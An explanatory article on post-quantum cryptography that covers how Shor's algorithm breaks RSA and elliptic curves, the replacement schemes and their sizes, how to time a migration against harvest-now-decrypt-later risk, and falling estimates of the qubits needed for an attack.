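# Post-quantum cryptography: preparing for quantum computers before they exist

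## What would a quantum computer break, and what replaces it?

Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography that runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by a quantum computer. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret or check a signature, using a public key that anyone may see and a matching private key that only its owner holds. Almost every secure connection on the internet starts with it. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could break the kinds in common use. A quantum computer capable of this, called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, does not exist as of December 2026, but governments and companies are already replacing the vulnerable cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first post-quantum standards in 2024. In a statement on 3 December,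 NIST (2026) told organizations to speed up the switch, starting with their most critical systems.

### What happens when a browser opens a secure page

*State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), from the network company Cloudflare, describes how a browser and a server set up an encrypted connection. They encrypt and decrypt the data they exchange with a shared-key cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which requires both to hold the same key. On a first visit they have no key in common, and the browser cannot simply send one, because anyone listening would see it too.

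Key exchange gets around this. In the classic version, due to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both sides start from two public numbers, such as a prime p = 11 and a base g = 2. The browser picks a secret exponent, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The server picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret exponent and divides by 11, and both get the remainder 4 (from 5³ = 125 and 8⁴ = 4096). An eavesdropper sees only the public numbers and the 8 and 5. To find the shared number, the eavesdropper must work out which power of 2 leaves remainder 8, which is the discrete logarithm problem. Trying every exponent is easy when p = 11, but nobody knows a practical way to solve the problem on an ordinary computer when p has several hundred digits.

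X25519, the key exchange that most of the web used until recently, does the same thing with points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. Attacks that are faster than guessing on ordinary remainders do not work on a well-chosen curve, so each side can send a key of only 32 bytes.

Key exchange alone does not confirm the server's identity to the browser. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the browser and another with the server, then read the messages and pass them along. Digital signatures prevent this. The server presents a certificate, signed by a certification authority, confirming that the public key belongs to the server. The server then signs the exchange with the matching private key. Many of these signatures use RSA, the oldest widely used public-key system. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can recover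 the primes can compute the private key.

An attacker can record traffic today and read it once a quantum computer can break the key exchange, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". To exploit a forged signature, though, an attacker must already have a quantum computer when the connection takes place.

The web's public-key cryptography rests on factoring and on discrete logarithms, ordinary or elliptic-curve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and confidence that they are comes from people having long tried and failed to solve them. That confidence can weaken even without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, in tests of unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, though none that affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

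### Shor's algorithm, with 15 as the example

Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats.

To factor a number n, choose some smaller number x that shares no factor with it and write down the remainders that x, x², x³ and so on leave on division by n. Sooner or later a 1 turns up and the sequence starts again. The exponent at which the first 1 appears is the period, r. At that point n divides xʳ − 1, and if r is even this expression splits into two brackets:

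(x^(r/2) − 1) × (x^(r/2) + 1)

Unless n divides the second bracket, each bracket shares a proper factor with n. Euclid's method for greatest common divisors (gcd) finds that factor quickly.

For n = 15 and x = 7, the first power of x leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15. Each later remainder comes from multiplying the previous one by 7 and dividing by 15 again, so 49 leaves 4, 28 leaves 13, and 91 leaves 1. The remainders then repeat every four powers, so r = 4. Half of r is 2, and 7² = 49, so the brackets x^(r/2) − 1 and x^(r/2) + 1 are 48 and 50. The factors of 15 are gcd(48, 15) = 3 and gcd(50, 15) = 5.

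Some choices of x fail. With x = 14, the square, 196, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so the brackets are 13 and 15, and neither yields a proper factor of 15. But Shor's paper shows that for a product of two different odd primes, as in RSA, a random x works at least half the time, so a few tries are usually enough.

For a large number, a laptop can do every step except finding r, which requires a quantum computer. A 2048-bit RSA number has more than 600 decimal digits and its period may have hundreds, so listing the remainders until they repeat would take far too long. A quantum computer's basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition, a weighted mixture of 0 and 1, and a register of qubits can be in a superposition of every number it could store. To factor 15, Shor's algorithm uses a register with 256 possible values. The computer puts this register into a superposition of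 all the exponents from 0 to 255, then computes the corresponding remainders of powers of 7 in a second register.

Reading the registers at this point would return only one random exponent and its remainder, so the algorithm first applies another operation, the quantum Fourier transform. Each possible reading has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of that reading. Unlike ordinary probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, and after the transform they cancel everywhere except at multiples of 256/r, here 0, 64, 128 and 192. A reading of 64 gives 64/256 = 1/4, and 192 gives 3/4. In both cases the denominator is the period, 4. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, which wrongly suggests a period of 2, but checking small multiples of 2 soon leads to 4. A reading of 0 doesn't help find the period, so the machine has to be run again.

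An ordinary computer imitating this would have to track each amplitude separately, and the number of amplitudes doubles with every added qubit. The quantum computer needs a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the square of the key's length. Doubling the length of an RSA key therefore slightly more than quadruples the attacker's work, so longer keys don't solve the problem. The same method, applied to a pattern that repeats in two dimensions, computes discrete logarithms, so it also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

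Hardware was still far from running this at scale in October 2025, when Cloudflare said the largest number a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15.

The obstacle is error, which is why reports on quantum hardware count physical and logical qubits separately. A physical qubit is an easily disturbed piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped ion. In May 1994 the physicist Rolf Landauer objected that a computation of a billion steps, about what factoring a serious key takes, would need each step to be accurate to one part in a billion, which experimenters thought unachievable. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls that the usual remedy, keeping copies and comparing them, also looked impossible because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Error-correcting codes turned out to work anyway. They spread the state of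 one logical qubit over several physical ones, nine in Shor's first full code and seven in a later one, so that the machine can detect and undo an error without reading the data. Within two and a half years of the factoring result, according to *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), theorists had shown that arbitrarily long computations are possible once the hardware's error rate falls below a threshold. Present designs would use millions of noisy physical qubits to obtain a few thousand logical ones.

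### Why AES and hash functions survive

AES has no repeating pattern of this sort. The general attack on it is to try keys, which a different quantum algorithm can speed up. Lov Grover found this algorithm at Bell Labs soon after Shor's. It finds the right item among N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps, while an ordinary search needs N/2 on average. AES with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so Grover's search needs roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. The table in the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* halves the security of AES, from 128 bits to 64 and from 256 to 128, and reduces that of RSA-2048 from 112 bits to zero.

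Even halving the effective key length overstates the threat. Zalka (1997) proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no quantum method of blind search is faster than Grover's, and that extra machines help little because they can only divide the keys among themselves. A quantum computer running a million steps a second would need about 460,000 years to find one AES-128 key. A million such computers would finish only a thousand times sooner, in about 460 years.

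Hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint, are in much the same position. Finding an input that matches a given 256-bit fingerprint would still take a quantum computer around 2¹²⁸ steps.

The common advice is to double the length of AES keys. Cloudflare calls the need for this a misconception. Longer keys add little overhead, but Cloudflare worries that organizations will spend their effort on AES-128 while RSA stays in place. NIST's practice supports Cloudflare's view, since its lowest security level for post-quantum schemes requires only that they be as hard to break as AES-128.

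### Five families of replacements

Designers of new public-key schemes need problems for which nobody has found a shortcut like Shor's. There are five main families.

Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding points close to the origin, or to another given point, in a regular grid with many dimensions. It often uses a form of this problem called "learning with errors", in which the attacker must solve linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes keys smaller but may also give attackers something to exploit.

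In code-based encryption, the sender encodes a message with an error-correcting code and deliberately adds too many errors for anyone without the private key to remove. Robert McEliece's system from the 1970s has resisted attack for over 40 years, but its public key takes about a megabyte, according to the wiki article *Post-quantum cryptography*. In 2025 NIST chose a more compact scheme, HQC, as the backup to ML-KEM.

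Hash-based signatures need only a secure hash function. The signer publishes a hash computed from many secret values, then signs a message by revealing some of them. These signatures are the most conservative choice, but they are large, and there is no hash-based key exchange.

A multivariate public key is a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution that only the owner of the private key can find. The signatures are very small, but the keys are very large. Researchers have found serious attacks on several schemes, including Rainbow, that added structure to shrink the keys.

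Isogenies are maps between elliptic curves, and schemes based on them assume that finding such a map between two given curves is hard. Their keys and signatures are the closest in size to those used today, but signing is slow, and researchers completely broke one prominent scheme, SIKE, in 2022.

The sizes below, in bytes, come from Cloudflare's 2025 survey and, for signatures, from Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do*, a comparison from mid-2026.

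| Scheme | Family | Use | Public key | Ciphertext or signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | elliptic curve | key exchange | 32 | 32 |
| Ed25519 | elliptic curve | signature | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-512 | lattice | key exchange | 800 | 768 |
| HQC-1 | codes | key exchange | about 7,000 for both | |
| ML-DSA-44 | lattice | signature | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | hash | signature | 32 | 7,856 |
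| UOV Is | multivariate | signature | 66,576 | 96 |
| SQIsign I | isogeny | signature | 65 | 148 |

The growth in size is tolerable for key exchange, and ML-KEM typically takes less computing time than X25519. Signatures are harder to replace because every candidate performs poorly in some respect. For example, a browser trusts about 100 root certificates and 30 public certificate logs, and Cloudflare estimates that their keys alone would take up 8 megabytes with UOV, one of the candidates.

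None of these problems has been proven hard either. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, but *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, advised continuing the transition because a much smaller quantum effort would break RSA and elliptic curves.

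### From Shor's talk to the first workshop, 1994–2006

Shor told nobody what he was working on, because he thought it was unlikely to succeed. He started from a paper by Daniel Simon on an artificial problem that a quantum computer could solve far faster than an ordinary one. Shor was on the program committee of the conference that rejected the paper, and had argued for accepting it. In April 1994 he solved the discrete logarithm problem and presented the result at a Tuesday seminar at Bell Labs. He solved factoring later that week. Shor recalls that the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani phoned that weekend to say he had heard that Shor could factor, although the seminar had covered only discrete logarithms.

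NIST held a conference that August because of the discovery, but its subject was quantum computation. Cryptographers looked for a replacement for RSA by checking which existing schemes Shor's method did not apply to. Code-based and hash-based schemes date from the 1970s, like RSA, and the first multivariate scheme from 1988. Lattice-based encryption followed in 1996. Of the five families, only isogeny-based cryptography began as a response to the quantum threat.

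Few of these schemes had seen practical use. Jacques Stern, an invited speaker at the first International Workshop on Post-Quantum Cryptography, wrote in his abstract that most public-key systems "are only present in textbooks". The workshop met in Leuven, Belgium, from 23 to 26 May 2006. On the website of PQCrypto 2006 (2006), its organizers named four systems that might resist quantum computers, one each from the hash, lattice, code and multivariate families, and asked which were secure and how efficient they were. The opening lecture was called "Can quantum computers be built?" Two other invited talks covered quantum algorithms, including one by Oded Regev on attempts to find a quantum algorithm for lattices.

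Much of the rest of the Leuven meeting was about breaking proposed systems. Jintai Ding and colleagues broke a multivariate system that its inventors had presented at another conference the same year, and Jean-Charles Faugère and Ludovic Perret reported solving a published challenge in less than a second. The meeting had no formal proceedings. The Lorentz Center's *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Algorithms*, the announcement of a later workshop, dates the start of a research community to the Leuven meeting. Conferences followed in Cincinnati in 2008 and Darmstadt in 2010.

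X25519 first appeared in the same year as the workshop, twelve years after Shor showed how to break this kind of cryptography. NIST opened its competition for replacements in 2016.

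## How can you decide when to start without knowing the arrival date?

*Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) gives the best-known rule for deciding when to start, which uses three numbers. X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years it will take to replace the cryptography, and Z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the cryptography now in use. If X + Y > Z, an attacker who records traffic will be able to read some of it while it still needs to be secret.

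Suppose an insurer's records must stay secret for 10 years (X), its migration will take 8 (Y), and the quantum computer arrives in 15 (Z). X and Y add up to 18, which is 3 more than Z. Records sent before year 5 stop being sensitive before the machine exists, and from year 8 the new cryptography protects everything. Records sent between years 5 and 8 are exposed. One sent in year 7, for example, is sensitive until year 17, so an attacker has two years in which to exploit it. To expose nothing, the insurer would have to finish migrating in five years or have started three years ago. Each further year of waiting adds a year of exposed traffic.

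In this arithmetic, nothing counts as safe until the last system has moved. An organization can shorten Y for its most sensitive connections by moving them first.

### Putting odds on the date

Nobody knows Z, and the rule gives only a yes or a no. A shop that would lose a little money gets the same answer as a government that would lose its informants. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) criticize this all-or-nothing answer in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*. The remedy is to replace Z with probabilities for different arrival dates and to put a price on the data.

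You can estimate the expected harm from each year of delay, as Shaw (2026) does in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*. In simplified form, this is the harm from losing one year's data, times the share of that data an adversary can record, times the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive. Shaw takes the odds from a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of arrival at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. On those figures, if data must stay secret for ten years after it is sent, the chance that its encryption becomes breakable within that time is at least 28% for data sent today and at least 51% for data sent five years from now.

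The table below applies the formula to an invented company whose data stays sensitive for ten years and whose adversary can record half of that data. The 5% column is for readers who think the experts' predicted arrival dates are far too early.

| Harm if an adversary reads one year's data | Cost of a year's delay at 5% | At 28% | At 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $25,000 | $140,000 | $245,000 |
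| $10 million | $250,000 | $1.4 million | $2.45 million |
| $100 million | $2.5 million | $14 million | $24.5 million |

Suppose moving a year earlier costs the company an extra $500,000, because the software is less mature and its staff have to drop other work. Whichever of these odds it believes, the company should wait if $1 million is at stake and move early if $100 million is at stake. The machine's likely arrival date affects the decision only in the middle row.

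Shaw found much the same in a study of four public software systems. The value of the data and the rate at which new data comes in explained 73–91% of the uncertainty in the cost of delay from the quantum threat, while the arrival date of a quantum computer explained only 3–17%. In MOSIP, a national identity platform, enrollment centers send packets of personal data that must stay secret for 50 years. Shaw estimated the cost of delay for these packets at about $800,000 a year from the quantum threat and $10,000 from ordinary theft. Counting the quantum threat moved them from sixth to first in the order of work. In a banking system that keeps records for 5 to 15 years, the quantum threat raised the amounts but did not change the order. In a demonstration web shop, the quantum threat was never larger than the threat of ordinary theft.

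Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documentation and had no record of actual losses to check them against, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The percentages also depend on how widely each input could vary. Still, an organization that cannot predict when a quantum computer will arrive can find out how long its own data matters, and that will often be enough to decide when to start.

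*GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem. It is best to migrate once the odds of arrival pass a threshold, which depends on the cost of migrating and the lifetime of the data. If the date is certain, this reduces to Mosca's inequality. Any official deadline therefore means accepting some risk, and how much depends on the kind of data. NIST has proposed disallowing the vulnerable algorithms after 2035. Allowing three years for migration, *GAUGE* puts the chance of exposure at about 18% for data with a five-year life and 83% for data with a thirty-year life. It assumes a much later arrival than Shaw's experts do, but whatever the odds, a single deadline would leave long-lived data at greater risk.

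Uncertainty is often a reason to put off an investment, because waiting keeps the choice open. Shaw credits another researcher, Baradziej, with pointing out that this reasoning fails when an adversary is recording encrypted data to decrypt later. Each year of waiting lets the adversary collect more data that a later upgrade can't protect.

In *Better secure than sorry*, the philosopher Eline de Jong argues that the odds of a code-breaking quantum computer are unknown, and that treating them as known is partly a moral choice people make because the stakes are high. De Jong then looks for a justification that doesn't need odds, using Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precaution when reliable probabilities are missing, the worst case is unacceptable, and people care little about what they might gain by going without precautions. The last condition is doubtful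 here, since skipping an unnecessary migration would save a great deal of money. De Jong replies that the cost of migrating would be acceptable if the machine did arrive, while a wholesale failure of security would never be acceptable. This argument is persuasive for a government or a bank, but less so for an organization that could live with its worst case. It also leaves open how much to spend, because de Jong had no solid estimate of what migration costs.

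### How an attacker would read old traffic

The reasoning about X assumes that someone is recording the traffic. To harvest now and decrypt later, an attacker first needs access to the route the traffic takes, for example through a tap on a fiber cable or the cooperation of an internet provider. Copying traffic there triggers no alert. The attacker stores the encrypted data along with the handshake, the opening messages in which the two sides exchange their public numbers. The attacker needs every byte of the handshake, because the session keys depend on a hash of it.

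In the small Diffie-Hellman example in the previous section, the recording would contain the public numbers 11 and 2 and the exchanged values 8 and 5. Years later, a quantum computer would work out that the 8 came from the secret exponent 3. The attacker could then use an ordinary computer to calculate the shared number, 4, just as the browser did, derive the AES key from it and decrypt the recording. The attacker would never have to break AES itself.

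Blanco-Romero and colleagues carried out this whole sequence on four common protocols, except that their modified software recorded the private keys a quantum computer would have had to calculate. With those keys, they recovered the plaintext every time.

The number of keys an attacker must break varies widely. In an older mode of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the browser sends a secret encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key, so breaking that one key opens every recorded session that used it. The current version, TLS 1.3, makes a fresh key pair for each full handshake, so the attacker has to run Shor's algorithm again for each one. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, can also repeat the key exchange during a connection. At the most frequent setting in the tests, breaking a 5-megabyte session would require 37 separate quantum computations, which would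 take about a day and a half at an hour each. The first machines will probably be slow and in heavy demand, so their owners would use them on a few valuable targets.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that storing 1% of a year's global internet traffic at commercial cloud prices costs about $1.1 billion a year, and storing all of it costs about $107 billion a year. The attacker must also keep paying to store traffic from earlier years, so collecting 1% for ten years would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. They call this economically trivial, which is an exaggeration for the larger sums, though magnetic tape would be cheaper and a selective archive far smaller. The estimates exclude the cost of getting access to the traffic, which is probably what limits most adversaries.

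### What is known about collection

The strongest public evidence concerns the United States. A 2014 law sets a five-year limit on how long intelligence agencies may keep communications they pick up incidentally. One exception, listed in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, covers any communication that is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning".

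The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers US signals intelligence, has a similar rule for its surveillance of foreigners abroad. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), which the government released in 2025, allows the agency to keep data that appears encrypted for as long as it is useful for codebreaking. Once analysts decrypt it, a new five-year limit begins. The practice is older than the current alarm about quantum computers. The website emptywheel (2013) published the text of an earlier, leaked rule, according to which the NSA needed to keep all enciphered communications for its codebreakers' databases.

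Under these rules, one very capable agency may keep encrypted intercepts indefinitely. The retention clauses do not state how much it keeps or mention quantum computers, and they are not evidence of what other states keep.

The public has mostly assertions about other states, and these have become more definite over time. The U.S. Treasury's *FAQs Financial Sector Risks Quantum Computing* told financial firms that adversaries "may be" collecting encrypted data. In December 2026 the NSA stated that they "are already collecting" it, in a press release quoted in Schneier's *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The sentence names no adversary and gives no example. An article in Tech Monitor quotes a more careful view, that harvesting is "a sensible working assumption". It also quotes Andersen Cheng, who founded a company that sells quantum-safe encryption and claims that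 the heads of several Western intelligence agencies have warned that such attacks are happening now.

Intelligence agencies can spend decades on intercepted messages. QNu Labs (2026), another vendor, cites the Venona project, in which American codebreakers worked on wartime Soviet messages until 1980 and exposed Klaus Fuchs, a spy in the Manhattan Project. They succeeded without a new kind of machine because the Soviets had duplicated key material, but they could exploit that mistake only because the messages had been stored.

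This is enough to assume that major intelligence agencies record and keep the encrypted traffic they most want. The case that anyone is storing an ordinary company's traffic is much weaker.

### What migration cannot save

New cryptography cannot protect copies that an attacker has already made. If the insurer's records had to stay secret for 30 years instead of 10, the dividing line would fall 15 years in the past. An attacker who had recorded everything since then could read it all while it was still sensitive. Migrating now would protect only data sent afterwards. The insurer could limit some of the damage, for example by changing passwords before the machine arrives, but it could not change a patient's diagnosis.

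Blockchains are an extreme case because anyone can download their entire history. Mascelli and Rodden (2025) use Bitcoin as their example in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They conclude that a network could secure its future by adopting post-quantum cryptography but still be unable to protect private data in the copies people already hold.

Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, disputes that choice in a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*. He points out that Bitcoin's transactions are already public, and that a quantum computer threatens the signatures that authorize payments. He accepts the argument for currencies such as Monero, which hide who paid whom. Thaler is right that a public list of payments contains nothing to decrypt, so the warning applies to ledgers that conceal something.

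### Signatures and long-lived devices

A forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the attack, so for most signatures the rule omits X and becomes Y > Z. The insurer has to replace its signatures before year 15, and the migration takes 8 years, so it can wait up to 7 years to start. Old signatures remain valid as long as people can tell that they predate the machine. A contract without a trustworthy date would lose that protection, because a forger could backdate a new one.

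*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, applies this version of the rule by adding the time before the migration starts to the time it takes and comparing the total with Z. In its model, networks that start in 2026 finish between 2029 and 2031, well before a machine that arrives in 2035. Networks finish too late in only one case, when they start around 2033 and the machine arrives early. The study attributes that risk to slow governance. The model does not remove one difficulty that Thaler raises, which is that Bitcoin's owners must move their coins to new addresses themselves, so nobody can protect abandoned coins.

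The spare years disappear when a device must trust the same key for decades. An industrial controller, for instance, may check each software update against a public key that the manufacturer built into it, sometimes in read-only memory. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a migration framework for wide-area networks, therefore calculates two margins for each service. The margin for secrecy is Mosca's X + Y − Z. The margin for authentication replaces X with the number of years the key, device or signed file must remain trustworthy.

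With Y at 8 and Z at 15, as before, a website certificate valid for one year gives 1 + 8 − 15 = −6, or six years to spare. A controller with a working life of 20 years gives 20 + 8 − 15 = 13. Every controller made during the eight years of migration, or in the five years before it, will still be in service when the quantum computer arrives. An attacker could then sign malicious updates that these controllers would accept. If the manufacturer can't change the key remotely, someone has to update each controller in person or replace it.

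Thaler adds that devices would receive their new cryptography as a software update, and they decide whether to trust an update by checking its signature. Once attackers can forge that signature, the manufacturer has no safe way to deliver the fix. He recommends adding hash-based signatures to software and firmware updates now. These signatures add several kilobytes to each update, which matters little because updates are infrequent.

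In December 2026 the two schedules moved closer together. After AI companies reported the weaknesses described earlier, the NSA advised an immediate transition for national security systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He still puts key exchange first, but he wrote that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing". Outsiders cannot check his inference because the companies have withheld their methods. But the inequality applies whether or not the attacker uses a quantum computer, and a mathematical discovery could shorten Z without any visible advance in hardware.

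### The case for waiting

Most people's data loses its value long before any of these dates. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made this point about the NSA's warning in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and its threat model is probably different from the reader's. Bellovin gives his Amazon purchase history as an example of data he would not much mind someone reading in 75 years.

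For data like that, X is close to zero and harvesting is no reason to hurry. But many organizations also hold longer-lived records. Blanco-Romero and colleagues give 25 to 50 years for health records and more than 7 for financial audits. An organization could sort its traffic and upgrade only the connections that carry such records, but for key exchange that may not be worth the effort. ML-KEM takes little computing power, and where software already supports it, turning it on everywhere may be easier than deciding which connections need it.

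A more serious objection is that early migration causes failures of its own. Thaler, whose employer invests in blockchain companies, expects bugs to be a far bigger danger than quantum computers for years to come. ML-DSA handles more sensitive intermediate values than elliptic-curve signatures do, so a careless implementation can leak the private key in more ways. Attacks that measure the side effects of a computation have already recovered secret keys from implementations of Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme. Researchers broke both Rainbow and SIKE using ordinary computers late in NIST's selection process, and anyone who had deployed either one would have had to migrate twice.

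Others have doubts about the mathematics. The NSA's urgency surprised Schneier because the new algorithms are all relatively young. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How fear of future quantum hacks could expose sensitive data now* (2023), the cryptographer Jonathan Katz had urged caution because three of the four schemes NIST had picked rest on fairly new assumptions.

For key exchange, Thaler himself gives a good reply, which is to run the old and new exchanges together so that an attacker must break both. A mathematical flaw in ML-KEM would then leave users no worse off than before. Thaler wants organizations to do this immediately wherever secrecy has to last and the added burden is tolerable.

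Signatures have no equally easy fix, which is why Thaler would let most of them wait. Writing around the end of 2025, he thought it highly unlikely that a quantum computer could break these systems within five years. That timetable now looks less secure. In spring 2026 Google sharply lowered its estimate of the resources needed to break 256-bit elliptic curves, and Valsorda said in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that he had changed his mind about the urgency. The December disclosures added to the doubt.

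Thaler would postpone only the deployment of these signatures. He wants Bitcoin's developers to start planning now, because agreeing on a plan and moving the coins will take years, however quickly quantum hardware improves. An organization that also puts off planning may have to rush deployment later, with less time to find the bugs he worries about.

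## When will quantum computers be able to break today's encryption?

Nobody can give a date, but researchers can estimate how large a quantum computer would have to be and compare that with the machines that exist. Under similar hardware assumptions, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025. Some designs from 2026 would need 100,000 or 10,000, but on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. In September 2026, the largest circuits that leading machines could run were still about 100,000 times too small.

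### From an algorithm to a machine

An estimate starts with a logical circuit, which sets out the operations of Shor's algorithm as if no errors occurred. Researchers measure the circuit's size by counting its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. Researchers count these gates because they account for most of the computing resources the attack needs on an error-corrected machine.

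*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google, 2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key of the kind Bitcoin uses would take at most 70 million Toffoli gates on 1,450 logical qubits. A slower circuit would need only 1,200 logical qubits but up to 90 million gates. Most of the computation consists of adding points on the curve. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), the attack takes 28 additions, each using about 2.3 million Toffoli gates in Google's faster circuit, or 64 million altogether.

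The next step is error correction, for which Google assumes that a physical gate fails about once in 1,000 tries and that the machine uses the surface code. This code stores each logical qubit in a patch of physical qubits on a flat chip, where each physical qubit interacts only with its four neighbors. In *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, Google's Craig Gidney (2025) explains that once the hardware is good enough for the code to help, quadrupling the number of physical qubits squares the error rate. The best experiment of 2024 used most of a 105-qubit chip to hold one logical qubit, with an error rate of about one in 1,000 per round of correction. Quadrupling the number of physical qubits would lower the rate to one in a million, and quadrupling it again, to roughly 1,600, would lower it to one in a trillion. Breaking RSA-2048 needs about that level of reliability or somewhat better,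 because a single run applies some 700 million Toffoli gates on a machine with 1,400 logical qubits, so there are around a trillion chances for an error.

The machine also has to prepare "magic states", special quantum states that it uses up performing Toffoli gates. Google's attack would use half a million of them a second, and making them would occupy about 25,000 physical qubits. With idle logical qubits stored densely, the whole machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

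The running time depends mainly on how fast the control electronics can read a measurement and choose the next operation. Google allows 10 microseconds each time and adds 50% for overhead, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The attacker can do half of the computation before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might see a payment, work out the private key and get a forged payment recorded first. Machines built from atoms or ions run 100 to 1,000 times slower. Babbush and colleagues expect the first such machines to threaten only keys that stay exposed for days or longer.

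### Why the RSA estimate fell

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a longer running time of about five days. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four in the reduction in qubits to smaller logical circuits and the rest to better use of the physical qubits.

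The 2019 circuit did its arithmetic on full-length numbers and needed roughly 6,200 logical qubits, according to *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026). The 2025 circuit needs 1,399 because it never holds the full number. It works through about 21,000 small primes, each 21 bits long, as Sharma and Lau (2026) describe in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. For each prime, it calculates a remainder, adds that prime's contribution to a running total stored in only 33 qubits, and then clears the workspace for the next prime. The total is approximate, but Shor's algorithm can still recover the answer from it. Most of the remaining qubits hold the exponent. This method saves space but takes longer, raising the number of Toffoli gates from 2.7 billion to 6.5 billion, spread over about nine runs.

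The estimated number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit fell from about 3,200 in 2019 to about 700 in 2025. Two techniques account for much of this reduction. Magic-state cultivation makes the special states in less space, and "yoked" surface codes add shared checks across several logical qubits, so that idle ones can be stored in smaller patches.

The circuits are still shrinking. Gidney's method uses the same address to look up each prime's table, so Sharma and Lau use one lookup for several primes. Together with other changes, this cuts the Toffoli count by 15% for a machine with 1,461 logical qubits and by 46% for one with 1,806. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* achieves the reduction in its title with a search guided by large language models. For the elliptic curve, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites circuits with 24.9 to 28.2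 million Toffoli gates, less than half of Google's count in March.

Some low estimates of the qubits needed are wrong. In March 2026, popular articles reported an algorithm that could break RSA-2048 with 5,000 physical qubits. It would calculate the powers of a number x on an ordinary computer and then load them into the quantum one. The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The “JVG algorithm” is crap*, dismissed the idea, since no ordinary computer could write out so long a list.

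### Fewer qubits, harder hardware

The surface code uses many physical qubits but needs only simple wiring on the chip. Quantum LDPC codes fit more logical qubits into the same hardware if distant physical qubits can interact. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that, with such codes, fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. Babbush and colleagues object that this design connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that does not fit on a flat chip, and that its codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. They think half a million simpler qubits would probably be easier to build.

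Lasers can move neutral atoms around, which makes it easier to connect distant qubits. Cain, Xu, King and colleagues (2026) combined this ability with high-rate codes in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, reaching the lowest qubit estimate so far. They acknowledge that substantial engineering challenges remain, and the attack would be much slower than Google's.

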